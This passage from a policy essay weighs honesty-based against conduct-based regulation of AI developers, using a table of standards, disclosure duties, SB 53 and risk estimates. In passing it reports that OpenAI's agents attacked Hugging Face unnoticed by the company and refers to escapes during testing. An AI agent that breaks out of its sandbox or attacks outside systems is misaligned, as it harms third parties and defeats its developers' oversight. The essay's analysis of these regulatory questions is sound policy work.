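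The best reply to people who would regulate conduct first is that they still need companies to be honest. A regulator can't forbid testing in insecure sandboxes without knowing which ones are insecure, and much of that information comes from developers. Honest reports aren't enough either, because a company may not know what its agents have done. OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack only when Hugging Face told it. Rules about conduct would need both inspections and accident reports, with penalties for lying in either.

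### Where the views really part

Some cases hardly divide these views, while others divide them sharply.

| What the company does | Same standard | Stricter standard | Looser standard | Conduct first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertises a failure rate that its own tests contradict | Penalize it | Penalize it | Penalize it | Penalize it, but fix the failures first |
| Says nothing about escapes during testing | Usually allow it | Require a report | Usually allow it | Require a report and stop unsafe tests |
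| Sincerely but wrongly says in an interview that a model is low-risk | Depends on the purpose and the evidence | Penalize it if the evidence was weak | Allow it | Judge the model, whatever the interview said |
| Accurately describes a dangerous model and deploys it | No deception | Require full disclosure | No deception | Stop the deployment |

One disagreement is over whether developers should have to disclose a product's dangers without being asked. Ordinary law mostly leaves it to buyers to ask, and bystanders have no one they can ask. Supporters of a stricter standard would require disclosure from the developer, which already has the test results.

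If the law excuses a company's honest mistake in an interview, the people who relied on its statement bear the loss. If it doesn't, the company may stop giving interviews about risk, and the public loses whatever it would have learned from them. The right choice depends partly on how many companies would stop.

Researchers could study that by counting how often developers discussed catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts before and after SB 53 took effect, and comparing large developers with companies just below the act's thresholds. The answer would be rough, because few companies fall just below the thresholds and developers had many other reasons to talk about danger in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face.

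The last case depends mostly on how dangerous the models are. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a million can reasonably let an honest company continue, but someone who accepts Amodei's estimate of one in four would find it strange to allow that risk merely because the company had described it accurately.
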